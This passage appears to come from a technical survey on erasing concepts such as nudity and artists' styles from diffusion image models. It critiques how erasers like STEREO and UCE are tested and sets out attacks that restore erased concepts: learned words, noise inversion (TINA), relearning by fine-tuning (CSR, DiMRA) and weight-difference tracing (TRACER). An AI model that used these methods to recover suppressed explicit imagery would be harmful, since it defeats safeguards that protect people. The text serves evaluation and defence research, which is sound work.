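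$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0(z_t,t) + s\Big[\Delta(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta(p_i)\Big], \qquad \Delta(p) = \epsilon_0(z_t,p,t) - \epsilon_0(z_t,t)$$

$\Delta(p)$ is the direction in which a prompt $p$ moves the original model's prediction, and $s$ sets the strength. The anchor prompt $a$ describes an ordinary scene that includes the concept, such as "parachute in the sky", and $p_1$ to $p_K$ are prompts with the learned words. The published formula also rescales part of each difference. Subtracting "parachute" from the scene leaves roughly "sky". Training moves the model's predictions for the concept's name and for the learned words towards this target.

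Suppose that, for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt, 0.6 with the anchor prompt, and 0.5 and 0.4 with two learned words. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction gives a direction of 0.4 for the anchor and an average direction of 0.25 for the words. With $s = 1$, the target is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.35, which is within the range of these predictions. ESD's target for the word that gives 0.5 would be −0.1, well outside that range. This stage probably does less damage than the search partly because its target stays within the range.

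Both the learned words and the new target matter. With the target but no learned words, concept inversion succeeded in 46.31% of cases for nudity. One learned word reduced this to 8.42%, and two reduced it to 4.21%. When Srivatsan and colleagues instead used the learned words with ESD's loss, the rate was 35.78% and FID was 38.06, and with the loss from Ablating Concepts, the rate was 86.31%.

### Resistance to concept inversion and its cost

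Srivatsan and colleagues ran concept inversion on STEREO and on earlier erasers. The table lists their attack success rates.

| Erased concept | Unedited model | AdvUnlearn | RACE | RECE | STEREO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 94.73% | 66.31% | 83.15% | 46.31% | 4.21% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68.00% | 51.80% | 95.60% | 55.20% | 17.00% |
| Tench | 97.20% | 91.00% | 92.60% | 93.60% | 9.78% |

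STEREO's lead is large on all three concepts. The nudity test used only 95 prompts, so 4.21% means four of them. (Miksa and colleagues probably took their 66.31% for AdvUnlearn from this paper, since the two papers' figures for the unedited model, ESD, RECE and AdvUnlearn match to the last digit.)

The attack produced Van Gogh's style more often on RACE than on the model with nothing erased. Results from a single learned word therefore don't reliably show the most an attacker could recover.

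Srivatsan and colleagues used different example pictures for training and testing but the same attack, so these figures show how well STEREO resists the attack it was trained on. Its results on other attacks are less consistent. For nudity, Srivatsan and colleagues measured a 4.21% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.35% with its own set of prompts, slightly worse than AdvUnlearn's 23.24%. It also reports a 16.90% success rate for concept inversion on STEREO, compared with 76.76% on AdvUnlearn. STEREO therefore still has an advantage against learned words, but no clear advantage against searches for real tokens.

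How much STEREO harms the model's other images depends on the measure. FID is a poor guide here, because the version of STEREO with no learned words scored 11.58, better than the 14.13 of the unedited model it was made from. The full version scored 15.70 for nudity, 16.19 for Van Gogh's style and 16.49 for tench, which suggests only a small loss. Lu and colleagues instead prompted erased models for unrelated concepts and ran a classifier on the pictures. It recognised the requested concept in 52.8% of STEREO's pictures and 75.0% of UCE's.

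*SuMa* also judges that STEREO's resistance to attacks reduces image quality. Its method builds one subspace for the concept and another for a similar concept, then trains the model to map the first onto the second, so that a garbage truck, for example, becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports attack success rates comparable to STEREO's, with a better balance between erasure and quality, and states that the method completely removes the concept. Those rates don't support the claim of complete removal, because STEREO's are above zero even for the attack used in its training.

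### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an eraser might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the eraser steers the model away from the concept when it is prompted for it, but the underlying knowledge may be intact. In destruction-based removal, the eraser lowers the model's overall probability of producing the concept, whatever the prompt. This distinction is close to the one Pham and colleagues draw between $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(x)$. Lu and colleagues use a suite of probes to look for signs of each mechanism.

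They tested seven erasers on ten objects and three art styles. Two of the erasers are new in this study and are designed to destroy the concept directly. Gradient ascent trains the model to become worse at generating the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to become better at it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint and, except in the last column, give the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept.

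| Eraser | Concept's name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned word | Added noise | Completed after 10 steps | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 68.2% | 71.7% |
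| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 61.7% | 52.2% |

The three erasers that best resist learned words are also the worst at unrelated concepts, so part of their resistance may be general damage.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD's substitutes varied. The researchers interpret a consistent substitute as a sign of destruction, because generation is still guided toward the concept but produces its nearest surviving neighbour. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. Ablating Concepts and *SuMa* do so by design, so consistency is weak evidence about any single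 eraser.

### Optimised inputs

UnlearnDiffAtk gives the model an optimized prompt, and textual inversion gives it a learned word. If either attack succeeds, some text input can still make the model generate the concept.

RECE's measured robustness can depend heavily on which of the two attacks is used. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 7.2% of the time, which makes RECE look about as robust as gradient ascent. Attacking with a learned word succeeds 58.2% of the time, close to the rate for ESD-x, which has no adversarial defence. RECE's own search for vectors to repair evidently misses many others.

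For gradient ascent and Task Vector, as for BARRIER, UnlearnDiffAtk instead succeeded more often than textual inversion. Textual inversion's 0.6% success rate on gradient ascent probably underestimates what an attacker could recover, since adding noise alone brought the concept back in 2.7% of pictures.

### Added noise during sampling

A deterministic sampler uses random noise only at the start. Lu and colleagues' noise probe also adds noise after every denoising step, in larger amounts than ordinary random samplers use, while still prompting with the concept's plain name. If an erasure method has only diverted the path from the name to the concept, the extra noise may move the latent off the diverted path and into a region from which the model still generates the concept.

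This probe is the cleanest in the suite because it gives the model no picture and no input fitted to one. It brought back the concept in 21.9% of pictures from UCE and about 30% of those from the two ESD models. In one case, it brought back a church that textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had both failed to recover.

Most of this effect may not need a special probe. In the same preprint, an ordinary random sampler produced the concept in 13.8% of pictures from ESD-u, 20.6% from ESD-x and 18.3% from UCE, compared with 1.0%, 3.6% and 4.4% for the deterministic sampler. For UCE, extra noise added less than four percentage points to the random sampler's rate. Lu and colleagues also tried several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept's name, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Testing a single setting can miss the fact that a user can undo part of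 the erasure by choosing another sampler.

Lu and colleagues support the probe by sketching a proof that added noise gives a positive probability of producing the concept. This is true even of a model that never learned the concept, because Gaussian noise can in principle lead to any image, so only the measured rates are informative.

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Lu and colleagues add another probe. They train a small classifier to tell whether a noisy latent contains the concept, and use its gradient to steer each sampling step. They report that this revives concepts even in some models where other probes had failed. But the classifier itself learned the concept from examples, so strong enough steering might produce something recognisable even from a model that had no knowledge of the concept.

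### Half-finished pictures and missing pieces

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. In the inpainting probe, the erased model receives a picture of the concept with the middle masked out and has to fill the gap. Lu and colleagues reason that a model with no knowledge of the concept should fail at both.

The completion test separates erasers that look alike under other tests. With a learned word, STEREO and Task Vector produce the concept at almost the same rate, 6.3% and 6.2%. When the original model does the first ten steps and the erased model finishes the picture, STEREO produces the concept in 21.2% of pictures and Task Vector in 6.1%. After only five steps by the original model, STEREO's rate is 3.2%, while RECE's is already 36.5%.

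The half-finished picture already contains some of the concept. After ten steps the latent may have the outline and main colours of a church, and any competent model would sharpen that into something like a church. The jump in STEREO's rate between five and ten steps could mean that having more of the concept in the latent triggers more of what STEREO still retains, or that it leaves less for STEREO to add.

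Comparing erasure methods helps a little, because they all received the same kind of partial picture. If that picture supplied everything needed to complete the concept, gradient ascent should have done as well as STEREO, which is about equally bad at unrelated concepts, but gradient ascent scored 3.2%. However, gradient ascent is not a neutral baseline, because it trains a model to be bad at this particular concept. It may therefore spoil a church that a model never trained on churches would have finished.

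The same problem is worse for inpainting, because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part kept from the original. It found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures across the seven erasers, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Lu and colleagues observe that STEREO and gradient ascent put little or nothing meaningful in the missing area, yet the classifier found the concept in 63.8% of STEREO's pictures and 61.7% of gradient ascent's. Most of those detections must come from the visible surroundings.

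An image-text score also measured how well the filled area alone matched the concept's name. This score separates the erasers better, ranging from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. A model can still continue a stripe or a patch of brushstrokes into the gap without using any knowledge of the concept. For example, Task Vector fills in a recognisable *Starry Night*, but much of the painting is already visible in the input.

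### A control for copying

As a simple control for inpainting, evaluators could run the classifier on the masked pictures before any model fills them. If it recognises the concept in 60% of them, an inpainting rate of 64% is little evidence that the model can still generate the concept. Evaluators could also mask the whole object instead of the middle, and score only what the model adds.

These tests need a negative control to separate recall from copying properly, as concept inversion does. Retraining Stable Diffusion without the concept would provide one, but it takes less compute to keep the unedited model and change the concept. The evaluator takes pictures of objects that did not exist when the training data were collected, adds noise up to the level that remains after ten sampling steps, and lets the unedited model finish them. A detector for the new objects then measures how often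 the model can reproduce an object from a partial picture alone.

If that rate were near 20%, STEREO's 21.2% would be no evidence of surviving knowledge. If it were 2%, most of the 21.2% would need another explanation. The new objects would have to be about as hard to draw as the erased ones, and the test would need more than a handful of them because the rates vary so much between concepts.

### TINA and inverted starting noise

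Xiang and colleagues argue that attacks and defences have concentrated on text, and that erasers cut the link from words to pictures without removing the model's visual knowledge. Their attack, TINA, uses no text. It starts with a picture of the erased concept made by the original model and works backwards through the erased model to find starting noise that should produce that picture. It then runs the erased model forwards from this noise with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks the result.

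A deterministic sampler computes each latent $z_{t-1}$ from the noisier latent $z_t$. Going backwards, the attacker knows $z_{t-1}$ and needs a $z_t$ that satisfies

$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed numbers from the sampler's noise schedule and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the erased model's prediction for an empty prompt. The unknown $z_t$ is on both sides. The usual shortcut puts the known $z_{t-1}$ into the network instead, at a small cost in accuracy. Without text, these errors built up until the recovered picture lost its style. TINA avoids this by adjusting $z_t$ at every step until the two sides of the equation nearly agree.

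The attack worked well on almost everything. For nudity, it succeeded against STEREO in 80.99% of cases and against AdvUnlearn in 78.87%, and no other attack beat it on any of the eight erasers tested. For Van Gogh's style, it had the highest rate on six of eight. The results for tench were the most lopsided:

| Eraser | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
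| ESD | 32% | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| EraseDiff | 8% | 2% | 34% | 68% |
| SalUn | 18% | 12% | 58% | 72% |
| ScissorHands | 6% | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| STEREO | 0% | 2% | 2% | 72% |

Nothing in the equation refers to the concept. TINA searches for noise from which the sampler can return to a given picture, and this may be possible even if the network encodes nothing about what the picture shows. A successful search is therefore much weaker than definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists, which is what Xiang and colleagues call it.

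A network that has learned nothing and always predicts zero would get the highest possible score for any concept. When the prediction is zero, the second term disappears, so each backward step multiplies the latent by a fixed number and each forward step divides by the same number. If those numbers multiply to 0.1 over the whole run, a value of 0.8 in the picture's latent becomes 0.08 in the supposed noise, and sampling turns it back into 0.8. The network therefore solves TINA's equation and reproduces every picture exactly.

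A trained denoiser is less extreme, but deterministic sampling with small enough steps is close to reversible for any reasonably smooth network. The table also suggests copying, because TINA's rates fall within ten points on erasers for which concept inversion's rates range from 0% to 58%. TINA's highest rate is on ScissorHands, which had badly damaged the model in Zhang and colleagues' nudity test.

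On Van Gogh's style, however, TINA succeeded in 44% of cases against STEREO and between 70% and 80% against the other seven erasers. If the score depended only on the starting noise, STEREO should not have stood out, so the state of the model has some effect. That effect may not involve knowledge of Van Gogh, since STEREO may simply have made the model harder to run backwards on this kind of picture.

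Xiang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of ESD models, using 50 inverted noises for each of four erased objects. The activations grouped by object, but the noises did not. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the noise activates knowledge of the concept. However, pictures of fish and churches differ in shape and colour, so a network that had seen neither would probably also respond to them differently.

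*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), an earlier inversion study, dealt with part of this problem by measuring how likely the recovered starting noise would be under ordinary random sampling. It was as likely as the noise recovered for pictures of other things. This rules out a case like the zero network, where the "noise" is a faint copy of the picture and no random draw would resemble it. The comparison still needs pictures of something the model never learned. If those also lead back to likely noise, likelihood doesn't measure memory either.

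*M-ErasureBench* includes an inversion test in which the attacker has no access to the erased model's weights. With an empty prompt, Weng and colleagues found the erased class in more than half of the pictures for most classes. This result is more informative in one respect than one obtained with the weights, because the attacker does not fit the noise to the erased model. It suggests that erasure mostly leaves the model's behaviour with an empty prompt unchanged, as one would expect of methods that train on the concept's name. When the attacker had the weights, only TARGET reduced the share of pictures showing the erased class to below half, and only for a few classes such as deer and horse.

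These attacks have little practical use for obtaining forbidden images, since the attacker must already have the picture the model will reproduce. A stronger result would be new pictures of the concept, in poses and settings the attacker did not provide.

### When a test becomes a training target

STEREO made concept inversion, previously a test, part of the training. The attack's low success rate still shows that an attacker who runs it in the standard way will usually fail. But it is now weak evidence about untried attacks, because STEREO was trained to resist learned words, while the developers of earlier models that resisted them hadn't prepared for that test. STEREO's higher rates under Xiang and colleagues' token searches and in the completion probe are what one would expect if some of its resistance is specific to learned words.

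An adaptive attack on STEREO would therefore vary whatever the search stage held fixed. It might learn several words together, start from many different points, or feed vectors directly to the denoiser. STEREO's final training uses only two learned words for each concept. When Beerens and colleagues tested ESD models, every region they sampled contained embeddings that revived an erased style.

An auditing-aware eraser, meaning one whose training includes the audit later used to test it, could treat TINA in the same way. Its developers would penalise the model whenever it reproduced a picture of the concept from inverted noise. Training could reduce that penalty by making the denoiser's predictions change abruptly near such pictures, so that the backward search never converges. The model could retain all its knowledge of the concept, and the audit would fail for much the same reason that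 PGD failed against k-WTA. Evaluators could check for this by taking smaller steps, refining each step for longer or switching to a different inversion method.

A low score would be suspicious even if the search worked properly. A model never trained on images of tench should reproduce a photograph of one about as well as it reproduces photographs of other unfamiliar things. If it reproduces everything except tench, its weights must still contain something that distinguishes tench from the rest. The target for an inversion audit should therefore be the rate for concepts the model never learned. That rate may be quite high, so zero is the wrong goal for training an eraser.

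## Relearning tests for models whose weights are released

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with a suitable graphics card can train the model further. Pham and colleagues excluded further training from their attack, and most erasure papers do the same. In a relearning attack, by contrast, the tester briefly retrains the erased model to see how easily the concept returns.

The restriction is reasonable because a learned word may supply the concept itself, and retraining, which can change every weight, is even more likely to do so. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) calls this the personalization–erasure paradox, in which the tools for customising a model can also restore what an eraser removed. No eraser could pass a test that requires the concept to stay absent however long the attacker trains.

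The amount of training needed to bring a concept back is evidence of whether it was erased. A model that has lost Van Gogh's style should need about as much training to produce it as a model that never had it. If the style returns much sooner, or returns after training on pictures that don't contain it, some of the knowledge must have survived. Users also fine-tune public models for harmless reasons, so a concept can come back without an attacker.

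### How "Erased or Dormant?" tested reversibility

Liu and Zhang used two methods to retrain ESD and UCE models made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering ten objects and five painters' styles. The first, a customisation technique called DreamBooth, trains the model on a few pictures of the concept and ties them to a rare word.

The second method turns ESD's training around. It trains the model's prediction for the concept's name $c$ towards

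$$\epsilon(z_t,c^*,t) + \gamma\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t)]$$

where $c^*$ is a broader term, such as "building" for "church", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The bracket is the direction that ESD subtracts, now with a plus sign.

An image classifier then looked for the erased object:

| Model | ESD | UCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased | 0.48% | 11.24% |
| Retrained with DreamBooth | 46.98% | 58.25% |
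| Retrained with reversed ESD | 76.68% | 48.80% |

The unedited model scored 74.88%, so reversed ESD fully restored the objects in ESD models. Each run took under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed the runs on cassette players, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the unedited model's pictures, but the other objects probably take about as long.

It is unclear which model supplied the predictions in the reversed target. Liu and Zhang credit signals inside the erased model, but their notation suggests the original. The original is more likely for ESD, because an ESD model's own prediction for the name already points away from the concept, and reinforcing it would deepen the erasure. If so, the test restored the objects using predictions from a model that could still generate them.

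DreamBooth has the problem described in the paradox, since it shows the model the concept. In the style tests on ESD models, it raised the average similarity between the pictures and a description of the style from 0.093 to 0.666, three times the unedited model's 0.219. A score that far above the unedited model's can't measure what survived erasure. Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE only suppress concepts. Other evidence supports this conclusion, but these two tests alone don't establish it.

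### Concept Score Relearning

In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sought a relearning attack that works on different kinds of image model. FLUX.1-dev, which is larger and newer than Stable Diffusion, also has public weights, but it is a flow-matching model, so it predicts a velocity (the direction from the clean picture to the noise). The attack can be used on both models because it needs only the difference between a model's predictions with a prompt and with an empty prompt.

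Let $f_\phi$ be the prediction of the original, unerased model, in whichever form that model uses, and $f_\theta$ the prediction of the erased model. The attack, CSR, builds the target

$$T = f_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\,[f_\phi(z_t,t,c) - f_\phi(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and trains the erased model to reduce the squared difference between $f_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ and $T$. This is the guidance formula used as a training target, and also ESD's target with the sign reversed. In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, and ESD's target was −0.1. CSR trains it back to 0.5 with $\eta = 1$, or beyond it to 0.8 with $\eta = 2$.

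The attacker needs no outside pictures of the concept because the original model generates them. CSR adds noise to these pictures and uses them only as points at which to compare the two models, but their content still matters. When Tae and colleagues replaced them with landscapes and left the target unchanged, the success rate for nudity on ESD models fell from 32.98% to 10.53% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.25% to 2.81% on FLUX.

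They tested six erasers on both models, adapting most of them to the model they weren't designed for. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found explicit nudity. Of the erasers, EAP tries to protect the concepts that erasure harms most, ConceptPrune removes individual neurons, and MACE was built to erase many concepts at once.

| Eraser | Stable Diffusion, erased | Stable Diffusion, after CSR | FLUX, erased | FLUX, after CSR |
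| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 0.70% | 35.79% | 3.51% | 33.33% |
| EraseAnything | 12.98% | 59.30% | 10.18% | 52.63% |
| Ablating Concepts | 10.53% | 38.25% | 18.60% | 53.33% |
| EAP | 1.75% | 33.33% | 1.75% | 53.68% |
| ConceptPrune | 23.86% | 55.09% | 9.47% | 51.58% |
| MACE | 1.75% | 20.00% | 2.11% | 58.25% |
| None (unedited model) | 52.28% | – | 19.65% | – |

CSR took about 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion and five on FLUX, using one data-centre graphics card. It also worked on other concepts. The average detection rate for violence across the erasers rose from 39.04% to 59.92% on Stable Diffusion and from 21.33% to 71.44% on FLUX. Results for artists' styles varied more. After CSR, a classifier ranked Picasso among the three most likely artists for 73.33% of FLUX's pictures, but ranked Van Gogh that high for only 22.00%.

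The FLUX column for nudity can't be measuring recovery alone, because the success rate for every erasure method ends up far above the unedited model's. This is probably because Tae and colleagues set $\eta$ above 1, which trains the model towards an exaggerated version of the concept. With $\eta = 1$, the success rate on ESD models was 17.89% for Stable Diffusion and 10.88% for FLUX, well below the unedited models' rates. These lower figures better indicate how much of the concept returned.

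CSR also depends on the original model for both the pictures and the target, and Tae and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs more than the erased model. An attacker who has the original could use it instead, so CSR is mainly useful to someone who wants the concept in a particular edited model. A successful attack doesn't by itself show that the erased model retained the concept, because a model that never learned it would also move towards such a teacher. Tae and colleagues don't test for this, as they compare their results only with the erased and unedited models.

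### Return after harmless fine-tuning

A cleaner test leaves the erased concept out of the fine-tuning pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues ran the strongest study of this kind in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They erased concepts with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on random material from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities and then prompted it with the erased names.

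For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the table shows how often a detector found the erased celebrities and how often it found three erased objects (cars, ships and birds). SDD is related to ESD.

| Eraser | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
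| ScissorHands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some of these models, such as SalUn's on objects, had never lost the concept. But EraseDiff's model drew none of the erased celebrities before fine-tuning and 69.3% afterwards. Other people's portraits could not have taught it which face belongs to Andrew Garfield's name, so that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

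Very little training was sometimes enough to bring back an erased concept. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, it began to generate them again within 20 training steps on 250 pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that some models treated with ESD, UCE, MACE or SDD also produced an erased object when prompted for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane".

To explain the effect, they analysed a simplified linear model in which the erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ and the fine-tuning gradients occupy another, $\mathcal{S}$. The part of the gradient that lies in $\mathcal{C}$ has at least the size

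$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the noise level and $\gamma$ measures the overlap. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't support a claim that broad, because they define $\gamma$ by the worst case. If even one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$, then $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The analysis offers a plausible mechanism, and the case for the effect rests on the experiments.

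UCE barely changed in any of the four tasks, which also covered the character Iron Man and unsafe content. But learned words easily bring erased concepts back in UCE models. UCE probably passes this test because it redirects the name itself, and training on other names doesn't undo that. Passing therefore doesn't show that a concept is gone, although failing is strong evidence that it was still there.

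George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return under fine-tuning, even when the prompts are general or unrelated. They fine-tuned on ten concepts in sequence, some chosen because they were close to the erased one.

*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned the effect into an attack called DiMRA, which fine-tunes the erased model on general pictures without the concept. The attacker doesn't have to know which concept was erased. On a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 50 art styles, Van Gogh's style returned in 91% to 100% of pictures from ESD models, depending on how long the erasure had run, and in at least 98% of pictures from Ablating Concepts and EraseDiff models.

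The general pictures in that experiment came from the unerased model, which may have pulled the erased model back towards its old weights more strongly than ordinary photographs would. Yuan and colleagues used real photographs in a smaller experiment. They used SalUn to erase cats from a ten-class model, then fine-tuned it on unseen photographs of the other nine classes. At the peak, 69.1% of the pictures it made for the label "cat" showed cats. This took a fair amount of compute, with up to 60,000 updates, three times as many as the erasure.

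Yuan and colleagues attribute relearning to the erasers' training objectives, which don't converge to a stable solution. The erased model stays close to the original, and further training on ordinary pictures moves it back. Their eraser, DiMUM, instead trains the model to link the concept's prompts firmly to other pictures, such as abstract paintings for Van Gogh. After 2,000 updates of erasure with DiMUM, DiMRA recovered the style in only 2% of pictures.

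DiMUM's result is good evidence that the new link is stable, but weaker evidence that the style is gone, because Yuan and colleagues scored only pictures made from the concept's own prompts. A model could keep linking "Van Gogh" to abstract images and still produce his style from a learned word, much as UCE models do.

### Identifying the erased concept from the weights

Most attacks start from a known target, but someone who downloads an erased model may not know what the developer removed. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that the edit itself can reveal the target, so keeping it secret may not protect the model.

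Their method, TRACER, compares the erased weights with the original ones. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a matrix and $x$ is the vector for a word, the length of $\Delta W x$ shows how much the edit changed the layer's response to that word. TRACER combines the changes from many layers into one matrix $G$, built from terms of the form $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$, and scores each word by its share of the total:

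$$\phi(x) = \frac{x^\top G\,x}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

Here $x$ has length 1, and $\mathrm{tr}(G)$ is the total strength of the edit. If the edit acts along a single direction, a word whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that direction scores 0.81, and a word with a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.04. TRACER first removes the structure that all words share, which would otherwise favour some words regardless of the edit. It then picks the best word, followed by the word that explains the most of what remains, and stops when no remaining word stands out.

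Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 12 erasers and counted a success only when it identified the exact set of erased objects. It succeeded every time in all but two settings, ESD with five objects and ConceptPrune with ten, where the success rate was 94%. It also identified the targets of AdvUnlearn and STEREO. The search took seconds, while comparing images from before and after the edit was much slower. When ESD had erased five objects, that comparison found only 16.2% of the targets, even though the number of targets was given.

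TRACER requires the original weights and a list of candidates that includes the erased concept. The standard list had 1,000 object names. A developer who releases only the erased model is safe from this method, but most erasers start from a public model. The main harm may be to privacy, since the edit could expose someone who asked a company to erase their face.

Even a perfect eraser would have to change the weights, so a trace of the edit doesn't show that the concept survived. But keeping the target concept secret is a poor defence once the edited weights are public, so the threat model should assume that the attacker knows it.

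### Relative relearning effort

The paradox has a practical answer, which is to compare the erased model with one that never learned the concept:

$$R = \frac{\text{effort to restore the concept in the erased model}}{\text{effort to teach it to a model that never learned it}}$$

Effort is the smallest number of training updates after which a detector finds the concept at a chosen rate. $R$ is the erased model's effort divided by the comparison model's. Both models should get the same training method, pictures and test prompts. If the erased model needs 40 updates and the comparison model needs 800, then $R = 0.05$, and the erased model has kept a great deal of its knowledge of the concept. A value near 1 means that this test found no sign of surviving knowledge.

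The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure for classifiers, the Anamnesis Index. It is based on the time a model takes to return to within a set margin of its original accuracy, and again a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning.

The unedited model must be able to reach the chosen rate. For nudity on FLUX, the rate must therefore be below 19.65%, because with a higher rate the test would measure how far training can exaggerate the concept. Damage from erasure can also distort $R$, since a damaged model may learn everything slowly. Evaluators can check for this by teaching both models an unrelated new concept and comparing how long each takes to learn it.

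Harmless fine-tuning is the extreme case. A model that never learned a celebrity's face will not learn it from other people's portraits, however long it trains, so the denominator is infinite and any real return of the face gives $R = 0$. The experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues are therefore more convincing than CSR's, although neither included a model that had never learned the concept for comparison.

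*UNO* (2025) compares how much of the forgotten class an unlearned model recovers after 50 updates with how much a model retrained from scratch without that class recovers after the same number. On CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, which suggests that the information was still there, but on handwritten digits every unlearned model recovered less. The models were small, and the comparison skipped ImageNet, a much larger collection, because training a model on it from scratch required too much compute.

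Stable Diffusion or FLUX would require even more compute. The control suggested for half-finished pictures, which needs less compute, would work here too. The time the unedited model takes to learn concepts newer than its training data gives an approximate denominator.

The result on digits is suspicious for the same reason as a very low score on an inversion audit. A model that resists relearning a digit more than a model never trained on it is either damaged or specifically blocking that digit. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains models to relearn slowly, but treats a model retrained without the data as the gold standard. These aims conflict once the unlearned model takes longer to relearn the data than the retrained model takes to learn it.

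## TRuST and other 2026 papers: what they tested and what they claimed

By 2026, developers could test a new eraser with optimised prompts, learned words, inverted noise or retraining. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, presented at the security conference CCS, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) explained unusually clearly which of these methods their attackers could use. They reported attack success rates close to zero against their eraser, TRuST, both for attackers who knew nothing about the defence and for those who knew everything about it.

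### How TRuST erases a concept

TRuST edits the denoiser's cross-attention layers. Earlier selective methods such as SalUn choose once, before training, which weights to edit. Mansi and colleagues found that every training step changes which weights matter most for a concept, so TRuST chooses again after each step.

To choose, the model draws a picture from the concept's name, and a separate network scores how well the picture matches the name. If $S$ is this score, TRuST selects the weight $\theta_i$ when

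$$\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right| > \mu + 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these gradients. A small change to a selected weight would therefore change the score far more than the same change to a typical weight. Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights concept neurons, and each training step updates only these.

TRuST has two versions. The influence version penalises the number of concept neurons. The sensitivity version penalises how strongly the noise prediction for the concept's name $c$ depends on the weights:

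$$L = \beta \log\left|\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\partial \theta}\right| + L_{\text{keep}}$$

Both versions include $L_{\text{keep}}$, the ordinary training loss on captioned photographs of other things. The influence version trains for 100 steps. The sensitivity version trains for 60, which takes about 15 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

Mansi and colleagues switched off all 14 concept neurons they had identified for "dog", without any training, and the model still drew dogs. They concluded that the information is spread across the whole network. TRuST selects concept neurons again at every step, so it can change more weights than it could with a single selection, but it never changes the text encoder or any denoiser layer outside cross-attention.

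### Static and adaptive adversaries

The static adversary in TRuST's threat model knows nothing about the erased model and prepares prompts in advance. The adaptive adversary knows the model's architecture, weights and erasure procedure, but can only enter prompts.

Mansi and colleagues ran three static tests on nudity. One used I2P, whose prompts they describe as written by a language model, although they came from real users. The other two, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, were transferred attacks. Neither queries the erased model, so the same prompts can test any number of erasers. Ring-A-Bell finds its tokens with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. MMA-Diffusion uses a substitute model to search for prompts that get past word filters and still produce the forbidden image. It can also alter input images to get past image checkers, but this doesn't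 apply when the erased model generates images from text alone.

For the adaptive adversary they ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The table shows the share of prompts that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

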